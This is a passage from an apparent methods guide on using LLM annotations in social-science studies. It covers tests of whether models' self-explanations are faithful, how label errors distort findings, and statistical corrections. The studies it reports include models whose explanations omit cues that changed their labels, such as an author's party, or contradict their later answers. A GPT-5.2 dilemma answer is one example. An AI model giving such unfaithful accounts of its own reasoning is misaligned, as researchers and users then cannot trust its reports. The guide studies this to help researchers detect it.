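As with the Norwell post, such a flip is an error only if the codebook tells coders to judge from the text alone. If coders may use context, the team can show one group the version with the party and another group the version without it, and see how often the human labels differ. If the party changes 12% of the human labels and 13% of the model's, the model uses it about as much as people do on average.

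An explanation can be unfaithful even when the change in label is justified. In the example from Atanasova and colleagues, the word "blue" rightly changed the label, but the explanation did not mention it. The team should therefore record separately whether the new label is defensible and whether the explanation includes what changed it.

A harder objection is that a cue may affect the label in a way that is hard to express in a short reason. The party line might make the model more likely to read "gift" as sarcastic, and "the author is being sarcastic" would then be a true account of the last step. Human coders who recognise sarcasm seldom list every cue that led them to it. Atanasova and colleagues raise a related possibility, that an inserted word may shift a model's attention to another part of the text, which then determines the label. They still expect the explanation to mention the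 inserted word, because the label would not have changed without it.

That is the right standard for the team's purposes, because a reader of the study needs to know that the labels depend on party, however indirectly. But the standard concerns what an explanation should disclose, so failing it does not prove that every stated reason is false. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that researchers usually do not know the process behind a prediction. An editing test only compares outputs, so it can reveal an omission but cannot show that an explanation is complete.

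The team can test the model more fairly by asking, for every post, which parts of the text and the profile affected the label. The question may prompt the model to name the party every time, so the team would again have to compare flipped and unflipped posts. Alternatively, the team can have the model propose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, then rewrites it as little as possible to change the label, and the researchers check whether the label changes. If the model replaces "can't wait" with "dread it" and the Norwell post keeps its label, the model was wrong about what its label depends on. If the label changes, the party line may still have affected the original label, which the team can check only by editing that line.

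## Checking explanations by prediction and by deleting words

The team tested the party line because it already suspected that the line affected the labels. Other tests start from the explanation, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand what influenced the model. If an explanation is right about what produced a label, it should help a reader predict how the model will label similar posts, and deleting the words it cites should make the model less likely to give that label. The model should also be able to name a small edit that would change its answer.

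### Predicting the label of a related post

In a prediction test, a person sees a post and the model's label for it, then guesses how the model will label a related post. They guess once without the model's explanation and once with it, and the explanation has value if it improves the guesses. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the person predicts the label of the post being explained, which tests little if the explanation reveals the label with a phrase like "the author opposes the ban".

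Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score the improvement with a formula they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. Dividing by $1 - A_{\text{without}}$ expresses the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible. A score of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0 means the explanations did not change accuracy, and a negative score means they lowered it.

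In the Norwell example, the related post is the same post with the Green Party version of its profile line. The model explained its original label, *against*, from the text alone, so a careful reader will predict *against* again. The model labels the related post *for*, so the explanation has encouraged a wrong prediction.

One pair of posts is weak evidence, so suppose the team collects 200 pairs. The wording differs in 160 pairs, and only the party differs in the other 40.

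| Pairs | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording differs (160) | 110 | 126 | 32% |
| Only the party differs (40) | 30 | 26 | −40% |
| All (200) | 140 | 152 | 20% |

The overall score is respectable even though the explanations mislead readers about the party. A team that cares about one cue should therefore score the pairs that vary that cue separately.

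### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets. Six consisted of records rewritten as short descriptions, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. To keep the related cases realistic, they used real records that differed in at most two features instead of making up edited versions. Five language models, including four of the 18, made the predictions.

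Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong even after reading the explanation.

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
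| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". They make up about 7% of cases for frontier models and about 15% for the smallest ones. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would drive on again.

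"Misleading" is a little strong for the whole column, because it includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation too. In other cases, the model may have answered inconsistently. The researchers estimated that a predictor that always knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 91%. The measured NSG was 34.9%, so randomness in the model's answers explains only a small part of the shortfall.

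To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations scored higher in every family, by a statistically clear 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the researchers conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. But the substitutes still scored between 28.0% and 33.2%, roughly nine-tenths as much as the originals, although the models that wrote them had no access to the computation they were explaining. Most of the gain therefore comes from having a sensible reason for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

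The predictors' errors help to explain this. In cases where the model kept its answer, they wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation that merely made the first answer look well founded could reduce these errors in much the same way.

Scores varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. Stance towards a car ban involves values as well as facts, so the team has little reason to expect a score near 42.8%. For the Qwen 3 models, short explanations were better for prediction than the much longer reasoning that preceded the answer. The reasoning may mention more of what influenced a label, but a predictor has to find it among several hundred words.

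### Human predictors, and predictors that ignore the explanation

All five predictors in that study were language models, and people may gain less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, a volunteer might see GPT-4's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

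A large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy is a bad result for anyone who reads explanations to decide which labels to trust. The volunteers' notes suggest why this happened. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but sometimes a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

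Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often, since they could apparently decline to answer. On the questions that the volunteers also saw, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, little better than chance for yes-or-no questions. Model predictors are cheap, but Hong and Roth's results give little reason to substitute them for human readers.

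A model predictor may not use the explanation. If it can classify "Ban petrol cars now" as *for* without help, it will usually predict the LLM annotator's label correctly whatever the explanation contains. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of this shortcut. They had language models predict the output of text classifiers, and chose the test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that were given only a description of the task and the names of the labels scored above 70%, so they must have guessed many of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it. Explanations added little, and helped most when the labels were easy to confuse, such as *anger* and *annoyance*.

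Telling the predictor to predict the model's behaviour may not help. The instructions in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) include "your goal is to predict the AI's behaviour, not to answer the question yourself", but when Poché and colleagues told their predictors to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell. Hiding the label names behind "Class 1" and "Class 2" made the best "explanation" one that only revealed which name belonged to which number, with no information about how the classifier worked.

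The car-ban team should include many posts that the LLM annotator labelled wrongly, because a predictor cannot guess those labels just by reading the post well. The team should also try several predictors, including some people, and publish their accuracy when they don't see the explanations alongside the gain when they do.

### Deleting the words that the model cites

If the model cites particular words as its reason, the team can delete them and see whether the label changes. If the software reports probabilities, the team can also measure effects too small to change the label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, gives the two usual scores. Comprehensiveness is how much the label's probability falls when the team removes the cited words, and a large fall suggests they mattered. Sufficiency is how much it falls when the team keeps only those words, and a small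 fall suggests they were enough to support the label.

Suppose the model gives *against* a probability of 0.90 for the Norwell post and cites only "gift" and "can't wait". Without those words, the post only reports that a third of Norwell's shops closed after a ban. That still reads as a warning, so the probability of *against* might drop only to 0.85, for a comprehensiveness of 0.05. With only those words, the post looks enthusiastic, and the probability might drop to 0.10, for a sufficiency of 0.80.

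Both scores are bad, but the model may have been right about its reason. The sarcasm depends on the clash between the cheerful words and the closed shops, and neither test preserves that clash. Deletion works better on a post such as "This ban is an outrage", where a single word expresses most of the stance.

Teams can also compare the words that a model cites with those that people choose. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) does this for four open-weight models, using film reviews, news articles about forced labour, and claims about climate change. For 104 climate claims, three people and the models marked the words in Wikipedia passages that supported or contradicted each claim. Cohen's kappa between each model and the people was only 0.12 to 0.24, even though the comparison included only passages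 that the model had classified correctly. On English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

The people did not agree closely with each other on the climate claims either, with an average kappa of 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or starting date given. Low agreement therefore reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the models' choices. Agreement with people also measures the plausibility of an explanation rather than its faithfulness.

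Brandl and Eberle ran a deletion test on the film reviews and the forced-labour articles but not on the climate claims, because some of the methods they compared had no clear way to handle a set of separate passages. Hiding the words that a model had cited reduced its confidence at least as quickly as hiding the words that people had chosen, which is moderately good evidence that the cited words mattered. However, confidence fell most sharply when they hid the most influential cited words first, and the effect was weaker when they hid the words in random order. They also tested only correct labels, so the results do not show whether models cite the right words when they make a mistake.

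### Deleting steps from a fact-checking explanation

An explanation of a veracity label often relies on facts outside the post, so there may be few relevant words in the post to delete. Researchers can delete parts of the explanation instead. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, had strong models check claims step by step and then removed one step at a time. They measured each step's contribution by how much removing it lowered the log-probability of the verdict. For the Norwell post, a step comparing "a third" with the register's 5% should contribute a lot to the verdict *false*, while a step about the sarcastic tone should contribute little.

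In explanations that led to the correct verdict, about 43% of the steps contributed negatively, meaning the verdict became more probable without them. Most of the others contributed almost nothing. The share of negative steps was about 42% when the verdict was wrong, so it does not help a reader tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

Two steps were enough to support the verdict in only about 3% of explanations, and four in about 13%. This is partly because Wang and colleagues set a strict threshold, requiring the selected steps to reach 0.99 times the original log-probability. Log-probabilities are negative, so the selected steps had to make the verdict slightly *more* probable than the full explanation did.

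These figures measure the steps' effect on a model that did not write them. Large models, such as Qwen3-235B, wrote the explanations, but the probabilities came from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. A step that made no difference to the small model may have been decisive for the model that wrote it, so the figures do not test whether the explanations were faithful to the large models' reasoning. The effect on the small model is the right thing to measure for the work's intended purpose, which was to select good training examples.

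The study also links long explanations to other researchers' finding that models label too many claims false. Reasoning models checked more details than ordinary ones and labelled more claims fake. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single failed check can be enough for a model to label a claim fake. A model might then label a post about Norwell *false* for getting the year of the ban wrong, even if the post's figure for the shops was right.

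### Asking the model for the smallest change

In a self-edit test, the model proposes the smallest change to a post that would flip its own label, and the researcher checks the edited post in a new session.

In text, nobody knows the smallest edit that would change a model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using simple records with two to four features. For instance, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran every possible combination of features through each model, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They used temperature zero for all seven models except o3.

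When the prompt asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the models' edits did so about 97% of the time on the income data, but they were much larger than necessary. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. A change that large is likely to flip the answer, but it reveals almost nothing about the model's threshold.

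When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the edits became too small, and only 36% of those on the income data flipped the answer. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income prompt for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, and 91% of its failed edits failed with every wording, so unstable answers were not the main cause of the failures, at least for that model.

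On the plumbers post, replacing the whole text with "I have no opinion on the ban" would be an excessive edit. The label would change to *neutral*, but the team would learn nothing about what made the original *against*. An overly cautious edit might change "told" to "informed" in "Has anyone told the plumbers?" and leave the label unchanged. If the model had predicted that this edit would change the label, the team would know that the prediction was wrong.

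*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports more encouraging results for large models. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that flipped the label rose by about 12 points with each doubling of model size. The 2025 study found no clear link with general ability, but its smallest open-weight model had 27 billion parameters, while the ten models started at about one billion, so much of the improvement may occur among smaller models. Changing the tone of a film review is also easier than finding a numerical threshold, because replacing "terrible" with "great" is often enough.

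When the model was prompted to name the evidence behind its label before editing that evidence, its edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important. But fewer of these edits flipped the label, so a team that chose a prompt by how sensible its edits looked would have chosen the less effective one.

### Comparing explanations with a simple classifier

Some researchers check explanations against a model simple enough to inspect. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* used DeepSeek-R1 to label and explain more than 100,000 texts at temperature zero. It also trained logistic regressions, which give every word a visible weight for or against each label. For each text, it listed up to five words that counted most in favour of the regression's label and up to five that counted most against it, then checked how many of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's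 explanation.

| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's label | Words in favour that it mentioned | Words against that it mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | Correct | 52% | 12% |
| | Wrong | 30% | 21% |
| News | Correct | 53% | 15% |
| | Wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 28% | 13% |
| | Wrong | 21% | 20% |

The explanations used words that are informative about the label, especially when the label was right. But the weights come from the regression, and DeepSeek-R1 may have reached the same label in another way. The paper describes its measure as agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness.

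In the study's deletion test on news texts, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% after the words that favoured the regression's label were removed, compared with 85.4% after random words were removed. Only about 7% of the labels differed between the two versions. The study cites this as evidence that the words affect DeepSeek-R1's labels, and they do seem to have a small effect. But most labels did not depend on them, perhaps because the rest of the article made its topic obvious.

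If the car-ban team trained a regression on its hand-labelled posts, the word "outrage" would probably make a prediction of *against* more likely. An explanation that quoted "outrage" would then score well even if the party line had determined the label.

### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare some of the model's outputs with others. In principle, a model could produce its labels in one part of its network and its explanations in another, and still pass the tests because training had made the two match.

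Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The results differed widely, which would be surprising if all the tests measured the same property. Their own method, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the label and to the explanation, then compares the two. If the party line contributed heavily to the label *against* but hardly at all to the explanation, the Norwell post would score badly. This method gets closer to the model's workings than a comparison of finished answers, but they still class it as a measure of self-consistency.

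They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness, so a failure is still evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. If a principle of not taking active measures had really determined GPT-5.2's first answer, it should also have determined the second, unless one of the answers was a random error.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that tests based on editing the input do not suit LLMs' explanations of themselves. Their paper gives three main reasons:

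- The same input can produce different labels and explanations from one run to the next.
- A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change a label, so a flip need not mean that the edited words were important.
- Deletion tests assume that each word makes its own separate contribution, and that the model relies on the input at all. Some models continue to assign a sentiment to a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses one.

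The team's repeated runs and harmless edits, such as the Chess Club line, already address much of this. The objection about separate contributions is more serious, as the sarcasm in the Norwell post shows, and no baseline resolves it. Even so, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if deleting the words that supposedly produced a label doesn't change the label, this can be evidence against the explanation.

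They also doubt that a model has any access to the process behind its own predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations had a small advantage over substitutes, which is some evidence that models do have such access. The position paper sets prediction tests aside in a footnote and suggests that researchers ask whether explanations help people make decisions. But it also insists that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so its proposal still needs a test of faithfulness, and it does not supply one.

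Supporters of prediction tests can reply that users mainly need to know what the model will do next. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that accurately explains that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The rule is bad, but the explanation is useful because it tells people when the model will refuse too much or too little. Similarly, if it were true, "I label every post by a member of the Motorists' Party *against*" would be the most useful explanation the car-ban team could receive.

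This is a good argument for measuring predictive value but a weaker one for calling it faithfulness, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does, because explanations by other models produced most of the same gain without any connection to the computation they described. Hong and Roth are more cautious: they measure whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior and do not claim that the explanations describe its internal process.

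The claims the team can make depend on which of these views it accepts. On Parcalabescu and Frank's view, it can say that an explanation omitted something that changed the label, or that the model's later labels contradicted the explanation, but not that an explanation which passed every test gives the real reason. On the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues, even the negative findings need support from repeated runs and harmless edits, and a deletion score alone means little.

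If the goal is predictive value, the team can report how much this model's explanations improved predictions on posts like these for the kind of reader it tested, without a theory of what happens inside the model. But that improvement is an average. In the invented example, explanations improved predictions across the 200 pairs overall but did not improve them for the 40 pairs in which only the party changed.

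## Using the labels in a study and reporting them

The car-ban team wants to report what share of posts oppose the ban and whether shopkeepers oppose it more often than other authors. The model's errors affect both results and can lead to a false finding even when its agreement scores are good.

### How label errors become findings

Suppose 20% of posts are really *against*. The model catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 10% of the other posts *against*. In 1,000 posts, it finds 160 of the 200 opponents and adds 80 of the 800 others, so it reports 240 posts, or 24%. If the team knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

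$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.24 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.20$$

Specificity is the share of the other posts that the model correctly keeps out of *against*, here 90%.

Now suppose the model wrongly marks 20% of the posts that don't express opposition when the author is a shopkeeper, perhaps because the profile affects its labels. Opposition is still 20% in both groups, but the labels give 32% for shopkeepers and 24% for everyone else, a false gap of 8 points.

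Applying one correction to the whole collection widens this false gap. If the two groups are the same size, the model wrongly marks 15% of the other posts overall. The formula then gives the correct total of 20%, but 26% for shopkeepers and 14% for the rest, a gap of 12 points. The team therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each group it compares.

Errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose posts against the ban get 30 shares on average and other posts get 10. A third of the posts that the model marks *against* belong in another category, so even if its errors are unrelated to sharing, the averages based on its labels are about 23 and 11, and the gap shrinks from 20 shares to 12. Fang and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation, where random errors in an explanatory variable cut an estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29.

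Labeling more posts does not correct this error. With 10,000 posts, an ordinary 95% interval around the model's estimate of 24% runs from 23.2% to 24.8%, which excludes the true figure because the interval accounts for the number of posts but not for the model's mistakes. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated regression in which labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

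### When large errors cancel

A correct total is weak evidence that the individual labels are correct. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, the small model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human coders. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Each error affected about 68 tweets, so the two cancelled out in the total, even though nearly a third of the tweets that Zephyr called hateful were not.

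The match depended on the mix of tweets. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets as hate speech in a collection where the true figure was 10%. The match also depended on the prompt, since the three other prompts in the audit gave totals between 36.6% and 47.0%.

### How often model labels change the conclusion

Baumann and colleagues measured this on a large scale. They replicated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, using at least five prompts per task at temperature zero. They formed 2,361 hypotheses by splitting each dataset into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and asking whether a label was more common in one group. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's. They counted the result from the model's labels as wrong if it showed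 a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction.

Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a difference for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. If the two kinds of hypothesis are weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion in 31% of cases. Labels from the smallest models, with about a billion parameters, did so in half of cases, barely better than the 53% random labels would produce. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimate of its size was off by about 40% on average.

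Some of these errors are less serious than "wrong conclusion" suggests. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, that counts as an error, although the results are nearly the same. In 39% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions, its estimate did not differ significantly from the human one. About half the hypotheses came from mechanical splits, such as by keyword or text length, that few researchers would choose. But Baumann and colleagues also dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed, which made the models' task easier.

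The risk varied a great deal between tasks. These are the shares of wrong conclusions for the tasks closest to stance and veracity.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of tweets on Section 230 | 52% | 22% | 28% | 25% |
| Stance of news passages on global warming | 58% | 30% | 17% | 23% |
| Misinformation in news headlines | 35% | 35% | 36% | 39% |
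| Fake or real news articles | 52% | 42% | 45% | 47% |

Larger models clearly did better on stance. On misinformation in headlines, all 18 models scored between 34% and 40%, so using a larger model didn't help. The models saw only the text and could write at most 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. A current model with a search tool would probably do better on veracity, but its errors may not be spread evenly between the groups in a study.

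Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices account for less than 1% of the explained variance in these errors, so a long, careful prompt does not in itself protect against them. Wording may still matter, because the regression explained only 15% of the variance and its two prompt variables recorded only whether the prompt included examples and how detailed it was. Wording also affects the accuracy of the labels, which the regression counts separately, and accuracy differed by more than ten points on average between a model's best and worst prompts.

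High accuracy did not prevent wrong conclusions either. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise warns that models with similar headline scores can differ enough to change a study's findings. The most useful warning sign was a result near the significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%.

Baumann and colleagues found no link between a task's risk and how well its human coders agreed. This is weak evidence, because dropping the disputed texts had left most of the tasks with perfect agreement or no agreement score.

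### Fixing the choices before seeing the result

Anyone who wants a particular finding can exploit this instability. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven strongest models, the figure was still 70%. An honest team can produce a false finding by accident if it keeps adjusting the prompt until the results look sensible.

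The closest follow-up with newer models is *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). Under its protocol, researchers settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, then register them publicly with rules for which future models qualify. They run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they cannot tune the prompts to that model before registering them.

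Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on two questions with known answers. They asked how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none) and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days (about half the time). In about 73% of cases, a configuration that gave a false result on one model did not do so on the next model released. In the registered test, six of seven false results disappeared on the new model, Grok 4.20.

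The food-diary result is weaker than it looks. A model counted as giving a false result if it chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 people. Random guessing would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so it would fail to repeat the result 69% of the time. Switching to a new model also doesn't protect against an error that both models make. If both misread shopkeepers' sarcasm, the false gap will appear again.

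Most teams cannot wait for a new model. The car-ban team can get much of the benefit by settling on a model and prompt before it compares any groups, and by publishing the result from every combination of the two that it tried.

### Correcting the estimates with human labels

The correction formula needs accurate error rates, which small samples don't provide. In the team's earlier check of 200 posts, the model marked 8% of posts *against* with a recall of 30%, and the formula corrects that share to 10%. But the interval for recall ran from 15% to 52%, and the corrected share falls from 26% to 5% across that range. The coder's own 200 labels also give 10%, with a narrower interval of 7% to 15%.

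Two newer methods combine the labels more efficiently. Egami and colleagues call theirs design-based supervised learning (DSL). Suppose the team has 10,000 posts and can label 500 by hand:

1. The LLM labels all 10,000 posts.
2. The team draws 500 at random for its coders, so every post has a known 5% chance of selection.
3. A simple statistical model learns from the hand-labelled posts to predict the coder's label from the LLM's label and other details, such as the author's job. With the error rates in the first example, it would learn that a post has a 67% chance of being *against* if the LLM says so, and a 5% chance otherwise. The team trains it on one part of the data and uses it on another, in rotation, so it never predicts a label it has already seen.
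4. The team calculates a corrected value for each post:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

5. The team averages these values to get a share, or uses them in a regression in place of the labels.

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction, $Y_i$ is the coder's label (1 for *against*, 0 otherwise), $R_i$ is 1 if a coder labelled the post and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selection. A post that the LLM marked *against* and no coder saw keeps the value 0.67. If a coder confirms the label, the value becomes 0.67 + 20 × 0.33, or about 7.3. If the coder rejects it, the value is about −12.7.

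Such numbers are meaningless for a single post. But each hand-labelled post represents 20 posts, so on average the differences between coders and predictions cancel any bias in the predictions. In large samples this correction works however inaccurate the LLM is, as long as the team knows every post's chance of being selected for hand-labelling and none of those chances is zero, which rules out using posts that somebody just happened to check.

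Confidence-driven inference (CDI), which Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, introduced, sends more of the doubtful posts to the coders. After labelling a post, the LLM answers a second question about how likely its label is to be correct. Coders label a first batch, from which a small program learns how this stated confidence relates to actual errors. It then gives the remaining posts chances of selection proportional to the square root of their expected squared error, and updates its estimates after every 50 to 100 human labels. For a simple share, the final estimate is

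$$\text{estimated share} = \lambda m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{Y_i - \lambda L_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $m$ is the share of all $n$ posts that the LLM marked *against*, and the sum runs over $S$, the hand-labelled posts. For each of those, $L_i$ is the LLM's label, $Y_i$ is the coder's, and $\pi_i$ is again the chance of selection. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on the LLM. At 0 it uses the human labels alone. The method picks the value that gives the smallest expected error, so poor LLM labels should do little harm.

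In tests on politeness, stance and media bias, CDI needed over 25% fewer human labels for the same precision. That saving depends partly on whether the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. Confidence did track accuracy in those tests, but Baumann and colleagues found a poor match across their 37 tasks. GPT-4o did better than most models.

If the software provides token probabilities, they may be a better guide to which labels are wrong than the model's stated confidence. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, combined the token probabilities of several models on a set of stance tweets. The 20% of labels with the lowest combined confidence contained about half the errors made by one of the models, Flan UL2. Ranking Flan's labels by the confidence score it stated, from 0 to 100, worked no better than ordering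 them at random.

### What correction costs

Valid intervals are wider, so a corrected study misses more real effects. Baumann and colleagues found that mixing human and LLM labels without correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. CDI reduced the rate to about 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially. But the corrected methods missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture.

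That comparison favors the uncorrected labels, partly because analyses that use them report more effects overall, whether real or not. A better benchmark is an analysis that uses only the human labels. On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, a lower rate than for any method that used an LLM.

This seems to contradict Gligorić and colleagues, whose estimate should be at least as accurate as one from the human labels alone. But their guarantee holds for large samples, and $\lambda$ is hard to estimate from 100 human labels when the category is rare. Baumann and colleagues also averaged over many tasks on which the models did poorly, and labels from a poor model do little to improve the estimate.

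In the car-ban examples, the gain in precision depends heavily on the model. With 500 random human labels and a true share of 20%, the interval is about 3.5 points either way. Adding labels from a model with 80% recall and 90% specificity narrows it to 2.6 points, the same as if the team had labelled about 880 posts by hand. With the weaker model from the team's own check, which had 30% recall, 200 human labels would give only as much precision as about 216 would give alone.

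### How many posts to label by hand, and which ones

For a total near 20%, 200 random human labels give an interval of about 5.5 points either way, and 1,000 give about 2.5. Comparing two groups takes more labels. Suppose 28% of shopkeepers and 20% of other authors really oppose the ban. With 100 human labels, half from each group, the team would detect that gap only 16% of the time, while with 1,000 it would detect it 84% of the time. About 500 labels are a reasonable target if the team reports only a total, and 1,000 if it compares two groups. The team would need somewhat fewer with an accurate model.

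Random sampling is the safe default, and Baumann and colleagues found that more elaborate schemes made little difference. But it can yield too few posts from a small group. If shopkeepers wrote 5% of the posts, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 of theirs. The team should then draw 500 posts from shopkeepers and 500 from everyone else, and weight each post by the inverse of its chance of selection when calculating totals.

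The team also needs separate posts to develop its prompt. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10% to 20% of the labelled posts to write prompts, 40% to 60% to choose between them, and 20% to 30% for a final score.

The correction also needs posts that weren't used to tune the prompt. The model will make unusually few errors on the tuning posts, so a correction based on them will be too small. For this reason, the team could depart from the suggested proportions, reserving its 1,000 randomly drawn posts for the final score and the correction and labeling another 200 or 300 for work on the prompt. Coders should label both sets without seeing the model's output.

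### What to report

A reader should be able to tell from the methods section how the model could have misled the team. For the car-ban study, that means reporting:

- **The run.** Besides the model, prompt and settings, the team should list every combination of model and prompt it tried, with the result of each, and say when it fixed the final choice.
- **Agreement.** The full table of human labels against model labels, with a chance-corrected score and its 95% interval. The team should say who the coders were, what they could see, and whether it had used any of the posts to develop the prompt.
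- **Errors by group.** Recall and specificity for shopkeepers and for other authors, with the number of posts behind each figure.
- **The correction.** The method and software, the number of human labels, and how the team sampled them. Results should appear with and without the correction, for example "The model labelled 24% of posts *against*; the corrected estimate is 20% (95% interval 17% to 23%)."
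- **The explanations.** Whether the model wrote them before or after the labels, what the team used them for, and the results of any test of their faithfulness.

Baumann and colleagues also ask researchers to release the human and model labels with the analysis code, so that others can try a different correction.

The last item on the list needs careful wording. This sentence would be unacceptable:

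> The model's explanations confirm that it judged posts by their content and ignored who wrote them.

This one would be acceptable:

> We used the model's explanations to find unclear rules in the codebook, and we do not treat them as evidence of why it chose a label.

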